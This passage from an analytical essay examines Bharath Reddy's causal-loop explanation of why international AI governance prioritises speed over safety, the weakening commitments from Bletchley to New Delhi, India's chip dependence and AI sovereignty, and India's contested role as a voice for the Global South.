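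The next test for the declaration was the UN Global Dialogue in July. In March, DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) asked whether the New Delhi text would shape that meeting or become a set of "largely ceremonial footnotes". In Geneva, India's minister did invoke the New Delhi summit, which shows that India wanted to link the two but not that the declaration changed anything there. Sharma does not mention the UN meeting or advise India on what to do with the declaration it had just secured. Sharma asks what leverage countries outside the small group of leading AI powers have over their own future, but does not try to answer.

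## Why global AI rules stay weak, and what India can bargain with

Takshashila's annual reports found that international forums change little, but they hardly explained why. Bharath Reddy (2026) offered an explanation in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, published on 31 July, a few weeks after the first UN Global Dialogue. He starts from the latest report's conclusion that every major power chose innovation over safety, and asks why that choice is so hard to reverse when civil society, regulators and even some governments want restraint.

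Reddy answers with a causal loop diagram, which shows how factors in a system raise or lower one another. In a reinforcing loop, a rise in one factor eventually leads to a further rise in that factor. In a balancing loop, it eventually leads to a fall, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the heating. His diagram has two reinforcing loops and one balancing loop.

### Two loops and a slow brake

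Reddy calls the domestic loop the "Build Race". A state that feels threatened adopts an industrial policy for AI, the policy attracts investment, and investment raises capability. Rival states do the same, so they all feel less secure and build more.

The "Sinking Floor" describes a cycle that keeps international rules weak. Insecure states refuse to bind themselves, so whatever they agree on is weak. Weak agreements damage the credibility of the whole system, so its rules don't reassure anyone. States therefore stay insecure and are just as reluctant to commit at the next negotiation.

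Reddy describes a "Lagging Brake" that counteracts both: people see harm, demand oversight and get regulation with real force. This should correct the problem, but harms surface slowly, so regulation comes late. Lobbying against regulation also grows with investment. As capable models become cheap, they spread to thousands of organisations, so regulators no longer have a few obvious targets.

Reddy sees two ways to change the outcome. The first is a "focusing event" that makes governments act before harm builds up. His example is Anthropic's model Mythos, which could exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously and led governments to consider oversight before release. The second is better monitoring, which would let regulators respond faster.

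Reddy writes that reinforcing loops can be "flipped". This is true in principle, because states that felt safer would build less and make more commitments. But both of his levers would mainly bring regulation forward, without making any state feel safer from its rivals. Mythos could even have the opposite effect, because a government that learns of a foreign model with such abilities has a new reason to want its own. Monitoring looks more promising if states can use it to check on each other, since that could build the trust they lack, but he does not develop the idea.

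### What "creative insecurity" means

Reddy puts "creative insecurity" at the centre of both reinforcing loops. The term comes from Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech. Taylor (2016) argues in *The Politics of Innovation* that politics matters more to how innovative a country is than domestic institutions and policies, contrary to common belief. Georgia Tech's *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) quotes him as writing that scientific progress creates winners and losers, and "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". Threats from abroad increase support for science and counteract that resistance.

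Taylor defines creative insecurity as, roughly, the amount by which foreign economic or military threats exceed the dangers of rivalry at home. *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), a review of the book of the same name, quotes this definition. Even a badly threatened country would have no creative insecurity if its domestic rivalries were equally dangerous.

In his talk *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2017) explained how to judge whether a country's domestic tensions outweigh its external threats. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war suggest that domestic tensions dominate, while a history of foreign conflict and heavy imports of food and energy suggest that external threats do. He scored more than 30 countries from 1 (strongly domestic) to 5 (strongly external) and plotted the scores against the countries' innovation rates. India is not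 on that chart, but elsewhere in the talk Taylor lists it among strong, durable democracies that were poor innovators.

Taylor's evidence is partly correlational, and he was explaining innovation, not treaties, but his evidence lends some support to the first steps of the Build Race. The Sinking Floor is Reddy's addition, and insecurity sometimes encourages diplomacy instead. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

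Research on China also complicates the Build Race. In *Insecurity and Ambition*, Aum and Wang (2022) used China's policies and its research and development spending to test whether it tries harder to innovate when foreign threats outweigh domestic ones. They found some support, but China also increased its research effort when foreign threats receded. They suggested that "creative ambition", a desire for global power and influence, was a second motive. According to Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, Aum thinks both motives drive the United States as well. If so, reassuring the two main rivals would slow the race less than Reddy's diagram implies.

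### Have the summits really declined?

A causal loop diagram is only a hypothesis, and Reddy doesn't estimate how strong any link is or how long the brake takes to work. He discloses that he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to brainstorm the diagram and copy-edit the essay. The diagram may still be right, but its links need independent evidence. For the Sinking Floor, he relies on the record of the AI summits. He sees a decline from Bletchley to New Delhi, with "broader declarations, thinner commitments", and writes that the two most capable states walked away in Paris.

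He probably means the United States and China. If so, he is wrong about China, which signed. This error matters more than the annual reports' mistake about the EU, because his argument depends on rivals being too insecure to cooperate, and only one of the two main rivals refused to sign in Paris. Fear of a binding commitment also cannot fully explain the American refusal, since the Paris statement was not binding.

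Safety commitments grew stronger between the first two summits, at Bletchley and Seoul, and weaker from Paris onwards. Ministers at Seoul were more specific about dangerous capabilities than the Bletchley signatories had been. Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, also made voluntary commitments there. They promised to publish frameworks defining when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

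The commitments companies made in New Delhi are an example of the later weakening. According to a May 2026 South Centre policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, the two commitments were to improve understanding of how people use AI in practice and to test models better across languages and cultures. Both are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The Paris summit did little on safety, but it produced $400 million for public-interest AI and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental effects, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Paris may have been the high point of the summits for new joint projects, although their work on safety peaked at Seoul.

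American support for the New Delhi Declaration is harder to interpret. It fits Reddy's account if Washington signed because the text required so little, but an account that can explain both a refusal and a signature is difficult to test. A change of government could explain part of the pattern more simply, since Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and his views on AI safety differed from his predecessor's.

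Other observers disagree about the trend. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* supports Reddy, arguing that the original focus on safety "has diluted over time". *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes the series as moving from aspirational declarations to implementation. Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, emphasise the growth in interest and representation. These views are partly compatible, because attendance can grow while commitments weaken, but the New Delhi text contains too many voluntary frameworks to count as implementation.

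Reddy also bases his argument only on the summits. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre brief. The panel cannot bind anyone, but it can assess evidence of risk, which is close to the monitoring Reddy wants. If the Indian government took his advice, it could start by supporting the panel.

### What India depends on

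Reddy had written about India's own options four months earlier, in the Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026). He compares the IndiaAI Mission's budget with the $91 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on capital investment in 2025. That is about 380 times the mission's average yearly budget.

He concludes that India should not try to build everything itself. He uses "sovereignty" to mean a resilient technology industry and the freedom to choose technology according to India's national interest. He expects a few companies to dominate the most advanced models and thinks a good outcome would be competition among companies from several countries, "even if none of them is Indian". India could then use an American model for one task, an open-source model for another and an Indian one where it works better.

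The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, similarly defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Reddy's essay contains little about regulation, but a government that cannot test a foreign model is in a weak position to bargain over its terms.

Chips are the clearest dependency. Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Pranay Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad examined it in *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, which the Takshashila Institution published on 20 May 2025. The framework would have given 18 trusted allies unrestricted access to advanced American chips and shut out countries under arms embargoes. India was in the middle group, which would have faced limits. Reddy and his co-authors thought India could still have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. They worried more that investors and skilled workers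 would prefer countries in the top group.

An executive at an American semiconductor firm disagreed, predicting at a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that India would soon exceed the limit of 50,000 GPUs. Chip companies have an interest in saying so, but the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs and the 20,000 promised in February 2026 would together pass 50,000, even without counting private data centres. The comparison is rough because the public pool mixes chips of different power. Most of the pool's GPUs were also idle in early March, so India might have reached the limit before it needed that many.

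The authors welcomed the repeal but expected Washington to keep controlling chips. They thought India had reason to develop a basic chip-making ability, but considered rapid progress "highly unlikely" because India relies on foreign software and machinery. They wrote that how much help India gets will depend partly on its position in the AI value chain.

### What India can offer

*Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, an earlier Takshashila Institution team blog, suggests that India could improve that position by becoming good enough at something that other countries would hurt themselves by cutting India off. India would not need to dominate any part of the AI industry. The blog names IT services and software talent as India's traditional strengths, but warns that AI could erode both unless workers retrain.

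Reddy's sovereignty essay adds practical applications in farming, health and education. He imagines an app that identifies crop pests. A specialised model trained on local soils, weather and diseases would diagnose the problem, and a small language model would let a farmer talk to the app in her own language. The main obstacle is data, much of which nobody has collected yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found many governments building data centres and computing clusters but only a few investing in national datasets, so good Indian data could be scarce and valuable.

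It is less clear whether any of this gives India leverage over the United States. Reddy says that leading AI companies won't build for farmers and patients who cannot pay much. Those users give India a reason to develop its own products, but an American company would not worry if India threatened to withhold access to them. Engineers and data centres are better bargaining chips because foreign firms already want them. Neither Reddy nor the team blog specifies what India should ask for in return.

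The team blog recommends the EU, Japan and Australia as partners, as Goswami did in his Paris article. These partners could make India's access to AI more reliable, but India would still need American chips. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* proposes that Washington recertify partly used GPUs for export to India's public computing pool. That would help India cheaply but deepen its dependence on American chips.

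India's interests, as Reddy sees them, also conflict with his hopes for regulation. He wants governments to support open-source AI because it lets countries switch suppliers and control their own data. But in his causal loop essay, the spread of capable models is one of the things that weaken regulation, so the open-source AI that gives India more autonomy would also make AI harder for everyone to regulate.

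Reddy and his co-authors on the chip essay also opposed building location tracking and usage controls into chips, citing cost, privacy and national autonomy. They called instead for a multilateral consensus based on "open standards and voluntary disclosure". Their objections are reasonable, but tracking and usage controls might also help states verify an agreement on AI. By July 2026 Reddy was arguing that weak commitments destroy trust in international rules. He may have changed his mind, or he may think voluntary disclosure is the most that states will accept.

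### Does India speak for the Global South?

In the sovereignty essay, Reddy calls India a "middle power" and does not base his case on the Global South. Other Takshashila writers have addressed India's role more directly, though mostly outside AI. In a column for the newspaper Mint that Takshashila summarises, Nitin Pai argues that India can offer a formula for improving global governance without first becoming a superpower. *When India and China speak for Global South*, a Takshashila commentary in the Hindustan Times, is more guarded. It calls the term "Global South" vague and contrasts India's hope of being a bridge to richer countries with China's use of the group in its competition with the United States.

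Chinese analysts dispute India's claim. Saxena (2024), in *Cooperate or Compete?*, a Takshashila brief, reports that they consider India too poor to finance other countries' development, too close to the West and mainly interested in its own status. By the time of the brief, India had held three "Voice of the Global South" summits without inviting China. Saxena finds the criticism simplistic and says the analysts ignore China's slowing economy and the failures of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

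Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, reasonably asked why any developing country would need India as a bridge to the rich world. The question is even harder to answer in AI, because anyone can download China's leading open-weight models, so India needs to offer something more. At the New Delhi summit, a senior official in India's IT ministry announced a commitment to share AI infrastructure and models with other Global South countries, according to Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. Many of India's subsidised GPUs are idle, so it could begin soon, as far as American export rules allow.

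Opinions differ on whether this role conflicts with India's national interest. ORF America's *A Common Agenda for the Global South* argues that the two align "rather seamlessly" on matters such as food, debt and representation in international bodies. Deccan Herald's *India's leadership aspiration of Global South suffers a credibility gap* suggests that India may struggle to combine strategic autonomy with bloc politics. On AI, India and poorer countries share an interest in cheap computing, skills and open models, but their interests could diverge over chips. Promoting India to the top group of the Diffusion Framework would have met many of Takshashila's objections on India's behalf without changing most developing countries' position. Bajpai (2026), in *How India can lead the Global South*, considers building coalitions more realistic than leading alone because of China's power. A coalition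 would also make it harder for India to accept a private deal and still claim to speak for others.

In their South Centre brief, Narayanan and Danish argue for a Global South voice through the United Nations. They say overlapping forums have pushed developing countries' priorities aside, and they want the summits' results to feed into the UN Global Dialogue. They also want technology transfer and finance, and suggest that the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General proposed could help pay for data centres. Because visas for Geneva and New York can be an obstacle, they want later sessions of the Dialogue held in the Global South, and cite the New Delhi summit as a precedent.

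Research ICT Africa, a policy research centre, is less impressed with the New Delhi summit. It calls the declaration's governance commitments "operationally thin" and regrets that middle powers formed no new coalition there. It plans to work on language data from local broadcasters and community archives, and on immediate harms such as targeted hate and election interference. It also plans to check whether the more than $200 billion of investment pledged at the summit serves the public.

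Narayanan and Danish focus mainly on what governments can obtain from one another, while Research ICT Africa also asks who benefits within each country. The UN route suits India better because it rewards hosting and diplomacy. But developing countries already negotiate there as the Group of 77 and China, so India would not be their only large spokesman. India could meet Research ICT Africa's harder standard only by producing results.

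India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has argued for both solidarity and national strength. In September 2026, he told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create new divides, as Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported. Days later at the United Nations, he said every nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, according to Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026).

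On 3 December he spoke in New Delhi at the Global Technology Summit, an annual conference that his ministry co-hosts. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) had advertised it by describing India as "a leading voice in the Global South". Jaishankar emphasised power. He described an "unstable equilibrium" in which technology spreads too fast for any country to control the international order as it once could, according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026). He wanted India to respond with stronger capabilities, reliable supply chains and trusted partners. Reddy recommends something similar in his sovereignty essay, but he suggests in his July essay that if every government responds to uncertainty by building up its own strength, none will feel much safer.
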